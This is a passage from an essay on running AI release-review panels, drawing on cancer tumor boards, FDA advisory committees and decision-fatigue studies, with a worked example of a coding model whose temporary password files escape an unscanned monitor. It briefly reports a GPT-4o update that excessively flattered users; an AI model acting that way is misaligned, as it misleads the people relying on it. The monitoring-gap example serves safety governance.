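Suppose that, in the case of the coding model for 2,000 engineers, the engineer has reproduced the security specialist's finding that the model sometimes copies a password into a temporary file. The lead developer calls this untidy but harmless, since the file never leaves the company's network. The other members don't object to that explanation, and the executive is keen to launch on Thursday.

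An engineer from the payments team knows that a nightly backup sends the folder containing these files to an outside contractor. A junior member of the monitoring team knows that the monitor doesn't scan that folder. Neither thought to raise this, because each fact is routine by itself. Combined with the specialist's finding, these facts mean that customers' payment systems could be exposed without anyone noticing.

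In an open discussion, the lead developer's explanation might well have ended the matter. With the procedure above, the meeting goes differently:

1. The coordinator's list already contains all three facts, because the form asked members what others might not know.
2. The lead developer answers questions about the temporary files and leaves, along with the executive.
3. The owners of the three facts present them, and the chair asks what follows if all three are true.
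4. Members give their judgments, starting with the junior monitoring engineer and ending with the chair.
5. The chair puts a draft recommendation on a shared screen and asks each member what is wrong with it.

The last step is to show the minutes on a screen as they are written. Members at the Dutch hospitals missed being able to see them, and one said that seeing "operation" written down lets a person who disagrees object immediately. Kee and colleagues recommend visible minutes but did not test them. On the release panel, seeing "full release" on the screen would give the payments engineer a last clear chance to object.

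Afterwards, the coordinator should privately ask every member, not just those who talked most, whether they held anything back. In the English breast cancer teams, surgeons and nurses rated their team's effectiveness above the average, while radiologists and pathologists rated it lower. If someone reports a doubt that the panel never heard, the coordinator should take it to the chair before the recommendation goes to the executive.

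## Setting the workload, the time per case and the breaks

Asking every member for a judgment, and then for objections to a draft, takes far longer than most British tumor boards spend on a patient. Researchers who observed 624 discussions at 24 meetings found that patients got three minutes on average and more than half got two minutes or less, according to Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017). Typically only three experts contributed. Soukup and colleagues quote a team member who told the charity that the team sometimes discussed up to 70 patients after a full day of clinics, and who suggested that nobody would want to be the last patient discussed.

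Dozens of claims about one model can overload a release panel's meeting as badly as 70 models would, though a panel will rarely have that many models to review.

### Two or three minutes per patient

Other studies report similar times. The three English teams that Soukup and colleagues filmed averaged 2.5 to 3.5 minutes per patient, though single discussions lasted from six seconds to more than 15 minutes. The review *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* cites a study in which head and neck cancer meetings averaged two minutes per patient.

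Boards are still busy. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026) surveyed 1,455 British staff and found that a typical breast cancer meeting covered 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes each. Thirty-seven percent of respondents said there was too little time to discuss patients adequately, though people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

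A short discussion can be adequate, because a harmless biopsy result may need only a minute. *Validation of the Measure of Case‐Discussion Complexity* (Soukup, Lajmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filmed English teams spent an average of 1 minute 13 seconds on their simplest cases and 4 minutes 32 seconds on their most complex ones. Two boards at a hospital in Missouri spent 8 minutes 42 seconds on their most complex cases. They had time for this because American boards choose which patients to discuss, and the Missouri boards averaged only about five per meeting. The reorganized Shanghai board allowed 20 to 30 minutes. Nobody has shown when extra time stops improving the decision, so a release panel can't copy a minimum time per case from medicine.

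### The London breast team

The most direct evidence on breaks comes from one breast cancer team at a London teaching hospital. Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues (2019), in *Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue*, observed 30 of the team's meetings, each about three hours long. A specialist nurse with no clinical role in the meetings used MDT-MODe to score 1,335 patient reviews, giving each review one score for information and another for contributions, both on a scale of 6 to 30.

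The researchers observed ten meetings in each of three phases. They changed nothing in the first phase. Before the second, the team replaced its lecture-style rows with a U-shaped layout and appointed a chair. Before the third, it added a ten-minute break for drinks and snacks, usually after 90 minutes.

| | Phase 1: no changes | Phase 2: new seating and chair | Phase 3: break added |
|---|---|---|---|
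| Reviews scored | 346 | 467 | 522 |
| Average time per patient | 3:20 | 3:00 | 2:06 |
| Information, first and second half | not given | 16.36, 15.10 | 16.00, 15.94 |
| Contributions, first and second half | not given | 22.67, 21.52 | 17.66, 19.85 |
| Contributions, whole meeting | 17.16 | 22.13 | 18.81 |

Without a break, both scores fell significantly between the first and second halves. With one, information held steady and contributions rose. (The paper's abstract misprints 22.67 as 27.67, which makes the fall look five times as large, and attributes these scores to the "baseline" when they come from phase 2.)

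The rise in contributions is weak evidence for the break. Between phases 2 and 3, the first-half score fell by five points, from 22.67 to 17.66. A break that comes after the first half can hardly have caused that, so something else must have changed. Its effect was larger than the improvement credited to the break. After the break, members still contributed less (19.85) than in the second half of meetings without one (21.52).

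Several things could explain this. The team had more patients in phase 3 and spent 30% less time on each. Members also disagreed about who was chairing, and some did not accept every chair. The researchers point out that the break did not lengthen the meetings and conclude that it made the team more efficient, but the team may equally have hurried.

The information score is more convincing, because it started at about the same level in both phases and fell only when there was no break. But the study covered one team and had no control group, and the observer knew which meetings had a break. The paper's averages for patients per meeting also imply about 1,590 reviews, so the observers may have missed one patient in six. Nobody checked whether the break led to better treatment decisions.

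### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse. Scores that fall during a meeting fit this idea, but they could also fall because the later cases are different.

Soukup and colleagues studied 822 filmed discussions and found that contributions scored 13.10 in the first half of meetings and 10.64 in the second. The later patients were simpler, and the teams had less time left for each. After adjustment for these differences, contributions still declined as the meeting went on, but the quality of information did not. The order of the agenda may explain some of the remaining decline. All three teams grouped patients by whether they needed a radiologist, a pathologist or both, and these specialists came in for their part of the list. A low score late in the meeting could mean that those patients needed fewer specialists.

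The researchers also counted interruptions, unfinished sentences and other broken speech in 24 of the discussions, and found 45% more in the second half of meetings. Most of the increase came from the breast team, whose count almost doubled in meetings of about an hour. The gynecological team's count rose by only 18%, although its meetings ran for nearly three hours. If tiredness were the main cause, the longer meetings should have shown the larger rise.

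Psychologists disagree about the effect even in the laboratory, where they usually give people one demanding task and then measure performance on another. *An Integrated Literature Review of Time-on-Task Effects* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) compares three meta-analyses. The average loss of performance was 0.62 standard deviations in one and 0.17 in another, and it ranged from 0.24 to 0.79 across different tasks in the third. Martin Hagger, who led the analysis with the 0.62 estimate, later coordinated a replication of one such experiment in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, which found an effect close to zero.

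Evidence from real decisions is also mixed. The London researchers cite a 2011 study in which Israeli judges granted parole less often as a session went on and more often after a meal break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who rarely win parole, tended to be heard last before a break. Some hospital research has found that the quality of endoscopies declines over a series of procedures. But a 2025 Swedish study of a large set of decisions by telephone nurses found no credible evidence of decision fatigue.

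The evidence on breaks is also uncertain. The 2019 review describes a simulated six-hour flight in which 14 crew members who had short hourly breaks felt more alert but did no better on a vigilance test. People may therefore be poor judges of whether a break has restored their attention.

A release panel should still take a ten-minute break about every 90 minutes. Members can use it to look up a fact or tell the coordinator something they were reluctant to say in the meeting. The break does not justify a longer agenda. The London team also reported that chairing while contributing to the discussion was tiring, and suggested handing over the chair at half-time. This is easy for a panel with a deputy chair.

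### Sorting routine cases from complex ones

The more obvious remedy for an overloaded meeting is to discuss fewer cases. In January 2020, NHS England issued a framework for "streamlining" tumor boards. Al-Hammouri, Almeida-Magana and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implementation of streamlining measures in selecting and prioritising complex cases* that the board discusses complex cases in full, while straightforward ones follow a protocol based on recognized guidelines and clear clinical consensus.

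Someone has to sort the cases before the board meets. *Greater Manchester Cancer MDT Reform Project* (Lilley, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician or small group meeting the coordinator to decide which patients need discussion, which can follow a protocol, and which aren't ready because something is missing. At Barts Health in London, such a group cut the weekly breast list from 89 patients to 57 (Longman, Wolstenholme and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Protocolisation and Triaging System to Streamline Breast Multidisciplinary Meetings*).

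*Streamlining urology cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* (Arang, Pratt and colleagues, 2026) describes a board in Kent in more detail. Every Wednesday, a urologist, a specialist nurse and the coordinator checked referrals against agreed criteria. For example, low-risk prostate cancers could follow a protocol, but any case with a missing scan or pathology report went to full discussion. Routine cases stayed on Friday's agenda. Any member could challenge the proposed plan, and nobody acted on it until the board endorsed it.

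Average meeting length fell from 158 to 135 minutes, even though the board covered more patients. The complex cases probably didn't benefit. They got 4.5 minutes each, while the average for all patients, including simple ones, was 4.9 minutes in weeks without sorting. The hospital used the time it saved to finish earlier. The Wednesday session also took three people up to 90 minutes, so the arrangement saved staff time only if about 12 or more people attended on Friday.

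The Friday check was useful. The full board amended 94 of the 266 routine plans (35%), mostly in small ways such as a different follow-up schedule. It reversed none of them and found no safety problem that required sending a case back for full discussion. However, members sometimes agreed passively when the scheme was new, so they may have missed some needed changes.

Removing easy cases also cuts discussion time less than it cuts the number of cases, because boards already deal with them quickly. Dropping the 223 cases in the simplest group from the 822 filmed discussions would have cut the number of cases by 27% but the discussion time by only about 13%. If the teams had given all the saved time to the 186 most complex cases, each would have gotten about six minutes instead of four and a half.

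Some researchers propose helping the sorting with a score, the Measure of Case-Discussion Complexity (MeDiC), which lists 26 features worth one to four points each. For example, a patient scores 9 for having a cancer (1 point) that is invasive (1) and of a rare type (4), along with serious heart disease (3). A score of 7 or more counts as very high complexity. In the Missouri study, trained assessors who scored the same patients usually gave similar totals. Some of the researchers on that study work for Roche, which has a clinical decision software business.

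Doctors may already sort patients in much the same way. In *Lower MeDiC score is associated with non-referral to multidisciplinary team meeting discussion*, bladder cancer patients with lower scores were less likely to be referred to a tumor board, although the patient register lacked data on ten of the score's 26 features.

MeDiC would need changes before a release panel could use it. It gives only one point for an inconclusive diagnosis, so a patient with no other difficulty would fall into the simplest group. But an inconclusive test is one of the best reasons for a release panel to hold a discussion. The score also counts only the difficulties that somebody has already noticed.

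The Manchester and Kent reports did not track how patients fared under the protocols, so whether sorting harms patients is unknown. In the Kent survey, 79% of respondents were confident that routine cases got appropriate care, but half of the board's members did not reply. Experience with sorting is also limited. In the Royal College of Radiologists survey, only 46% of staff knew of the 2020 guidance, and 13% of those who did said their meetings had fully adopted it. New guidance should follow in spring 2027, according to Clinical Services Journal's *National Cancer Plan risks falling short, warns King's Fund report*.

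Discussing every patient also has risks. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Multisociety proposals for reforming patient pathways and decision making* warns that the sickest patients cannot wait another week or more for a decision.

### When the pressure is a launch date

A tumor board hurries because other patients are waiting, but a release panel is more likely to hurry to meet the developer's launch date. In that case, a shorter discussion only helps the developer keep its schedule, without freeing time for other cases.

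Testing before the meeting has come under the same pressure. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote that it had evaluated the company's o3 model in a relatively short time with only simple supporting software. It expected the model would have performed better if METR had put more effort into the evaluation.

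A tester who runs out of time tends to underestimate what a model can do. A panel should treat a low score from a hurried test as a lower bound on the model's ability and ask what the tester would have tried next. The case file should state how much time each tester requested and received. Automation can speed up the tests, but people still need time to read the logs and investigate odd results.

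The panel can keep the launch date from dictating its schedule by having the coordinator book the meeting only after the file is complete and the claims that need discussion have been counted. If a test finishes late, the meeting is held later.

### Forty claims in a three-hour meeting

Suppose the file for the coding model that 2,000 engineers will use contains 40 safety claims, such as that the model cannot change its own monitor or that it loses its memory after each session. A three-hour meeting split evenly among them would give each claim 4.5 minutes, enough time to read it out and ask one question about it. A complex cancer case in Kent gets the same amount of time.

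The coordinator and an expert from outside the developer's team could instead sort the claims beforehand. A claim would count as contested if any one of these is true:

- two members disagreed about it on their reading forms
- the evidence comes from a single test, or from one that ended early
- the developer has changed the model or its tools since the test
- severe or irreversible harm could follow if the claim is false

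One reason is enough to treat a claim as contested, so a low total score cannot hide a serious doubt. Suppose 30 claims turn out to be routine and need five minutes each (150 minutes), while ten are contested and need 45 minutes each (450 minutes). The panel then needs ten hours, more than three times what it had planned, and could split that time into four sessions on separate days.

| Session | Contested claims | Routine claims | Discussion time |
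|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 150 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 150 minutes |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 150 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 150 minutes |

Contested claims come first in each session, since the review of routine ones is harmed least if members tire or run late. The 45 minutes is a guess at how long it takes to hear the evidence, question the developer's team and let each member give a view. A panel should time its first few discussions and adjust the figure.

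Some claims will be put in the wrong group. The claim that the model's temporary files never leave the company's network would look routine to anyone who didn't know about the nightly backup. Members should therefore see both lists in advance, and any single member should be able to move a claim to the contested list. Each move adds 40 minutes, so a panel that expects three moves should book 12 hours. For seven members, that is 84 hours of work, or about half a person-month. By comparison, the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on a single argument.

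If the executive insists on launching on Thursday and can give the panel only three hours before then, the panel has time to discuss four of the ten contested claims, as long as members confirm the routine ones in writing. It could approve a trial whose safety depends only on those four, such as one with 50 engineers who have no access to the payment software. The other 1,950 engineers would wait until the panel had discussed the remaining six claims.

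## Reaching and recording the decision

Members of a release panel may still disagree about the risk after several sessions. The panel therefore needs a rule for combining their judgments into one recommendation, and it should choose the rule before anyone knows which recommendation it would produce.

### Four rules applied to the same estimates

Suppose a delay would cost $20 million and a harmful release would cause $1 billion in losses. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected loss from releasing the model is $20 million (0.02 × $1 billion), the same as the cost of the delay. The panel should therefore hold the model back when the chance of harm is above 2%.

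Three members read the file. Two put the chance of harm at 1%, and the third puts it at 8%.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus | No decision until somebody changes their mind |
| Majority vote | Release, by two to one |
| Average of the probabilities | 3.3%, so hold |
| Any one member can halt | Hold |

A majority vote doesn't account for how far each member's estimate is from the threshold. The two members who favor release have estimates one percentage point below it, and the third member's is six points above. At the average estimate of 3.3%, release has an expected cost of about $33 million, well above the cost of waiting. The majority also tends to outvote the one reader who spots a rare fault, as the earlier arithmetic on lone alarms showed.

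The effect of a consensus rule depends on what happens when members can't agree. If the model is held until everyone accepts its release, each member has a veto. If the model is released unless everyone wants to stop it, one member can force the release. A panel can also appear to agree when a member with doubts keeps quiet.

Letting any member halt a release causes many needless delays. If each of seven members wrongly objects to 10% of sound models, independently of the others, 52% of sound models will receive at least one objection.

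Averaging makes the best use of what members believe, so it is a reasonable main rule, but it can mislead when its assumptions are wrong.

### What the average assumes

A simple average gives every member's estimate the same weight. The result in this example doesn't depend much on equal weights, because the average stays above 2% as long as the third member's estimate gets more than one-seventh of the weight (1% + 7% × 1/7 = 2%). The panel could consider the third member much less reliable than the other two and still have good reason to wait.

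Members must also estimate the same thing. If one is thinking of any leaked password and another of a $1 billion incident, the average of their estimates is meaningless. Everyone should therefore use the definition of harm in the case file.

The result also depends on the method of averaging, so a panel that picks its method after seeing the estimates can get almost any answer it wants. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, which here is 2%, exactly the threshold. The median (the middle estimate) is 1%, which favors release. The ordinary average is appropriate if one of the three estimates is correct and nobody knows which.

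An average of low estimates is also easier to push up than down. If two members write 1%, the third can block the release by writing anything above 4%. A member who wants to launch and writes 0% instead of 1% lowers the average by only a third of a percentage point. Members therefore have to give evidence for their estimates, and the chair should question any estimate that has none.

The 2% threshold holds only if a delay is certain to prevent the harm. If the developer has an even chance of finding and fixing the fault during the delay, waiting removes only half the risk while the loss from waiting stays the same, so the threshold doubles to 4%. The average of 3.3% would then be too low to justify holding the model back. A panel that delays a release should therefore specify what the developer is to do in that time.

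The threshold also depends on a value judgment about how much worse a harmful release is than a delay. If a harmful release cost only 20 times as much as a delay, the threshold would be 5%. The developer should not choose this ratio alone, because it pays for the delay but may bear only part of the harm. A company that expected to bear a tenth of the $1 billion and counted only its own costs would release any model with less than a 20% chance of causing the harm.

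### When an outlier should prompt more evidence

When one panel member estimates 8% and the other two estimate 1%, the first has often seen something the others haven't. Before the panel averages the estimates, the other two should look at the log or test the first member relied on and estimate again. They may move to 8% themselves, or find an error that brings the first member down to 1%.

If a further test could settle the matter, the panel can roughly estimate the test's value. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the true risk is 8% and a two-in-three chance that it is 1%.

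| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | $33.3 million |
| Hold | $20 million |
| Test first, then decide | $13.3 million, plus the cost of the test |

The last figure is lower because the panel would hold the model, at a cost of $20 million, only if the test confirmed the higher risk (a one-third chance). Otherwise, it would release the model at an expected cost of $10 million (a two-thirds chance). The panel could therefore justify spending up to $6.7 million on the test, including the cost of any delay. If the $20 million is the cost of a 60-day delay, the test could take up to 20 days and still be worthwhile.

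This suggests combining two of the rules. The earlier rule for lone alarms still applies, so one member with specific evidence or a decisive test can pause the release for a fixed time, after which the panel decides by the average. If no test could resolve the disagreement, for example because members differ about how determined attackers will be, the panel should use the average immediately and record the dissent.

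### How FDA advisory committees vote

The nearest regulatory comparison is the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These panels of outside experts review difficult cases involving drugs and medical devices and give the agency nonbinding advice. They usually meet in public for a day and vote on questions the agency has set.

*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how committee members voted aloud in turn until the summer of 2007. Each member gave their name, their vote and often a reason, then passed the microphone on. Since that summer, all members have voted at once, at first mostly by raising hands and later by pressing buttons, and they explain their votes only after the count.

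FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) attributes the change mainly to the risk that early votes can sway later ones. The guidance also asks chairs to draw out every member's view before the vote, avoid leading questions, and allow no discussion of what the question means during the vote. It rejects secret ballots because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

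Voters seem to have followed one another under the old system. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that about half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of sequential votes were cast this way. On a typical committee of 11, that is about one vote per question. The estimates come from a statistical model because nobody can observe what a panelist privately believed.

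Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that about half of the members at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021 were temporary, so this tendency could affect many votes. A release panel that brings in an outside virologist for one meeting should expect the virologist to be more prone to herding too.

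*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% before the change to 26% after it. Adjusted for product type, committee makeup and other factors, the fall was smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%. Members also directed more of their questions at one another, shared the speaking time more equally and discussed a wider range of subjects. The paper's explanation is that people who must vote before seeing their colleagues' votes have more reason to ask for their views beforehand.

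About half of the fall in unanimity was associated with wider discussion. This doesn't prove that the discussion caused the fall, because a difficult drug could lead to both a wide-ranging debate and a split vote.

The results for safety are encouraging but uncertain. Among drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved, the share later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness fell from 8.6% (6 of 70) to 3.4% (5 of 145), but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for time on the market. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later needed one fell from 32.6% (14 of 43) to 8.8% (6 of 68), a statistically significant difference.

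All committees changed at the same time, so the study has no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest in those years, after *The New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 members of a 2005 committee on painkillers had ties to drug companies. And some committees may have voted simultaneously before 2007. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers a heart device panel from 1997 to 2005 and includes meetings with both kinds of vote. Members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to be in the minority under either kind, so simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of those who speak first.

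Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate that deliberation makes FDA committees significantly more accurate. A release panel should therefore discuss the evidence, and then everyone should submit a final probability at the same time.

Panels may not need probabilities. Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members*, read 990 explanations of yes-or-no votes on cancer drugs and found signs of difficulty in only 92 (9.3%). One member said, "It was 51-49 in my head". They conclude that yes-or-no votes usually capture members' views and warn that numerical votes may be harder to interpret.

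But even an easy vote can hide what a release panel most needs to know, which is how likely its members think a disaster is. A member who sees an 8% chance of disaster might comfortably answer yes when asked whether the model is probably safe. The wording of the question also mattered on the cancer committee, where members had more difficulty when the FDA asked whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks than when it asked whether to approve the drug.

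### How often the FDA follows the advice

The FDA usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 262 of 298 votes on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 (88%). This could be because the committees persuade the agency, because they predict what it was going to do anyway, or because the agency arranges meetings to get the answer it wants.

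Studies disagree about whether the FDA or its advisory committees are stricter. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) covers 376 voting meetings on both drugs and devices from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice 22% of the time, more often when the committee was divided. In three-quarters of these departures, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee. In the later study, most departures were approvals of drugs that the committee had voted against.

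Timing accounts for much of this difference. Daval and colleagues checked new drugs both one year after the vote and in November 2022.

| | After one year | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 85% | 97% |
| Not approved after a no vote | 88% | 67% |

When the FDA approved a drug after a no vote, it did so a median of 700 days later, by which time new evidence may have appeared. Many of these approvals were not true overrides. But the agency seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence. Only eight of 325 votes revisited an earlier question, and in six of those the committee changed its answer from no to yes.

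In other cases, the FDA went against its advisers more directly. Advisers voted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in. It also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after a nearly unanimous vote against it, a decision that drew heavy criticism.

The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to show a trend, because three or more departures would happen about 9% of the time at the old rate.

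The fall in the number of meetings is clearer. The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that all the agency's committees together held 38 meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Officials complain that the meetings are slow and costly and that some advisers have conflicts of interest. George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug center, said of panels on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed," according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*.

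An organization that can choose when to convene its advisers can avoid their advice without overruling them. Even if a developer followed its panel nine times out of ten, outsiders would need to know how many releases it never sent to the panel before judging it careful.

### What becomes of tumor board recommendations

As noted earlier, doctors carry out 64% to 96% of tumor board recommendations, but not all of the rest were rejected. In *Guideline adherence and implementation of tumor board therapy recommendations*, a study of stomach, bowel and related cancers, patients received exactly the recommended treatment in 64% of cases and a different treatment in 21%. The other 15% were unknown because the patients weren't followed up. Excluding those cases, the rate is about 76%.

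How often doctors follow a recommendation also depends on its type. In the same study, doctors fully carried out 86% of recommendations for surgery but only 54% of those for chemotherapy, which they often had to change during treatment. *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* reports high adherence to recommendations for tests and treatment, but only about a third of recommendations to join a clinical trial led to enrollment.

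*Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* reports why treatment at a hospital in Bonn departed from the board's recommendations. Treatment differed from 8.3% of the 3,815 recommendations. The patient's wishes explained 36.5% of these departures, and the patient's death explained 26%. A doctor's decision based on other illnesses or side effects explained 24.1% of the departures, which is about 2% of all recommendations.

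Elsewhere the reasons are often missing. Schweiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ernst and colleagues in which 58.8% of departures from recommendations were associated with a lack of documentation. Some of the doctors probably had good reasons, but an auditor can't distinguish them from doctors who forgot the recommendation or simply disagreed with it.

### When a company overrides its own panel

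Most of the reasons that justify departing from a recommendation in medicine don't apply to a company that releases an AI model against its panel's advice. The patient's wishes have no equivalent, because a customer can decline to use the model but can't accept, on a hospital's behalf, the risk that someone else might use it to attack that hospital.

New facts are a better parallel, because an unexpected medical problem can make a recommended operation impossible, just as a new test result can overturn a panel's main concern. *Adherence to interdisciplinary tumor board recommendations*, a study of two German cancer centers, reports that the centers' certification rules require doctors to bring such a patient back to the board. A developer with new evidence should likewise return to its panel rather than treat the evidence as permission to ignore the panel.

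The remaining case is an executive who overrules the panel without new evidence, simply because they disagree. The closest medical parallel is a doctor who changes a tumor board's plan on their own judgment, but the doctor usually gains little by doing so, while the executive gets to launch the system. The FDA is also better placed than the executive to overrule its advisers, because it doesn't sell the drugs it approves.

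A developer should usually be free to override a panel's approval and hold the model back, because doing so mostly risks the developer's own money. The exception is when users need the new model to fix a danger in the old one.

Well-documented cases from AI companies are rare, partly because few companies publish what their reviewers advised. In June 2024, *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test. Microsoft first disputed the account and then confirmed it. Nobody had asked the board about the test, so Microsoft did not overrule any advice from it.

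In the other case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter its users excessively. The company said the next month that some expert testers had told it before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because test scores and trials with users looked good, then began withdrawing the update within days. The testers were not a formal panel, and this case doesn't show how often such doubts are groundless. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. This supports letting a panel member pause a release over even a vague doubt when the member can name a missing test.

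### What the record should contain

The record lets someone who was not at the meeting see what the panel decided and why. In the coding model example, suppose the panel has discussed four of the ten contested claims and is considering the smaller trial.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | May 50 engineers with no access to the payment software use the model for 90 days? |
| Threshold | Hold above 1%, because a severe incident would cost 100 times as much as delaying the trial |
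| Evidence seen | Third version of the file, raw logs and the repeated password test; six contested claims not discussed |
| Judgments before the meeting | Five members at 0.5%, one at 1%, one at 8% (average 1.6%) |
| Final judgments | Five members at 0.5%, one at 1%, one at 2% (average 0.8%) |
| Decision | Release with conditions |
| Dissent | The security specialist would wait until the monitor scans the temporary files |
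| Conditions | The nightly backup skips those files; an engineer from another team checks this before launch and every week; the trial stops if a check fails |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or earlier if the developer retrains the model, adds a tool or has a serious incident |
| Override | Only the chief executive, in writing, under the disclosure rules below |

The threshold is lower than in the first example because delaying a small trial does less harm than delaying a full launch. One member's estimate fell from 8% to 2% between the two sets of judgments, and the record should include the reason, which here was the change to the backup. Without the first set, a later reader would think the panel had nearly agreed from the start.

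The dissent should state what would change the dissenter's mind. If the monitor later misses a password, the panel will know who predicted the miss and on what evidence.

Each condition needs someone to check it and a consequence if it isn't met. A condition such as "improve monitoring" has neither, and the developer could claim that almost anything satisfies it. For the expiry entry, Brundage and colleagues recommend combining regular reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with new reviews after major events and automated checks for changes to the system's settings.

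Deciding whether to attach names to the judgments is harder. The FDA publishes every member's vote. Urfalino and Costa quote the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who favored open voting because it exposes voters to public opinion, but made exceptions where it would give particular interests power over them. A developer's employees fit that exception, since an executive who sees their votes may also decide whether to promote them. A release panel could publish outside members' names and give employees' names only to the coordinator and the board of directors' safety committee.

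The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the record but not to edit the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit reports go in full to executives, the board and sometimes regulators, with a redacted version for everyone else. The same arrangement would suit a release panel. The public version should always include the decision, the number of dissenters and the expiry date, because none of these would help an attacker.

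To override the panel, the chief executive should have to identify the finding they reject, give their own estimate of the risk and explain why it differs from the panel's. The board's safety committee should receive this in time to stop the launch. The company should then publish the override within, say, seven days, and let the panel publish a reply. If the full reason would reveal a security flaw, the company can withhold the details but should still disclose that it overrode the panel.

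The coordinator should also keep a list of every release, including internal ones, noting whether and when the panel reviewed it and whether the company followed the advice. The list would show any release that had no review, and the coordinator should report it to the safety committee in the same way as an override.

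## Checking whether the panel gets decisions right

A good record shows how a panel reached its decision, but someone still has to check whether the decision was right. One test is to give the same file to a second panel. If the two decide differently, the result depended partly on who served on the panel. Hospitals have run this test several times.

### The same five patients at 21 boards

In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent five patients' files to the tumor boards of 20 German hospitals and one Austrian hospital. All five had soft tissue sarcoma that had not spread, and all were fit and wanted the fullest treatment. Each board treated the files like requests for a second opinion, without knowing what the other boards had advised.

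| Tumor | Boards choosing the most popular plan |
|---|---|
| Groin | 3 of 21 (14.3%) |
| Shoulder blade | 13 of 21 (61.9%) |
| Back of the abdomen, returned after surgery | 7 of 21 (33.3%) |
| Back of the abdomen, slow-growing | 11 of 21 (52.4%) |
| Behind the knee, surrounding an artery | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |

The paper gives a figure of 9.3% for the last patient, which is impossible with 21 boards. No more than two boards recommended the same plan for that patient, so a second opinion from another of these hospitals would almost certainly have differed from the first.

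The members of each board agreed almost completely with one another, with the boards rating their consensus at an average of 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. A release panel whose members all agree therefore has little reason to assume that another panel would reach the same decision.

Some of the differences were small. Roohani and colleagues counted two plans as different if they put the same treatments in a different order, or if only one included heating the tumor. When they ignored whether extra treatment came before or after surgery and whether it included heat, the median share choosing the most popular plan rose from 33.3% to 47.6%. Several plans may also have been equally good for the same patient. A release panel has fewer options, so two panels should agree more often on the decision, though perhaps not on its conditions.

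### One team judging the same case twice

A panel can also disagree with its own earlier decision. Heart teams, in which surgeons and cardiologists choose between bypass surgery, stents and drugs, have tested this by reviewing old cases. *Implementation and consistency of Heart Team decision-making in complex coronary revascularisation* (2016) reports a test with 40 cases that one hospital's team had discussed at least six months earlier. Researchers presented the same data to a panel that did not know the first decision, and the new recommendation matched the first in 80% of cases. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be from about 64% to 91%.

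How often a panel changes its own answers affects how to interpret its disagreements with others. In *Comparison of Heart Team vs Interventional Cardiologist Recommendations*, blinded heart teams differed from the cardiologist who had originally treated the patient in 30.3% of cases. If a team changes its own answer in 20% of cases when nothing about the patient has changed, much of that disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency rather than evidence that cardiologists choose badly. The two figures come from studies of different hospitals and patients, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. A release panel that changes 30% of developers' plans should likewise find out how often it would change its own decision if it reviewed the same plan again.

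### What kappa measures

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two panels each approve 90% of models. Even if they decided at random, they would both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

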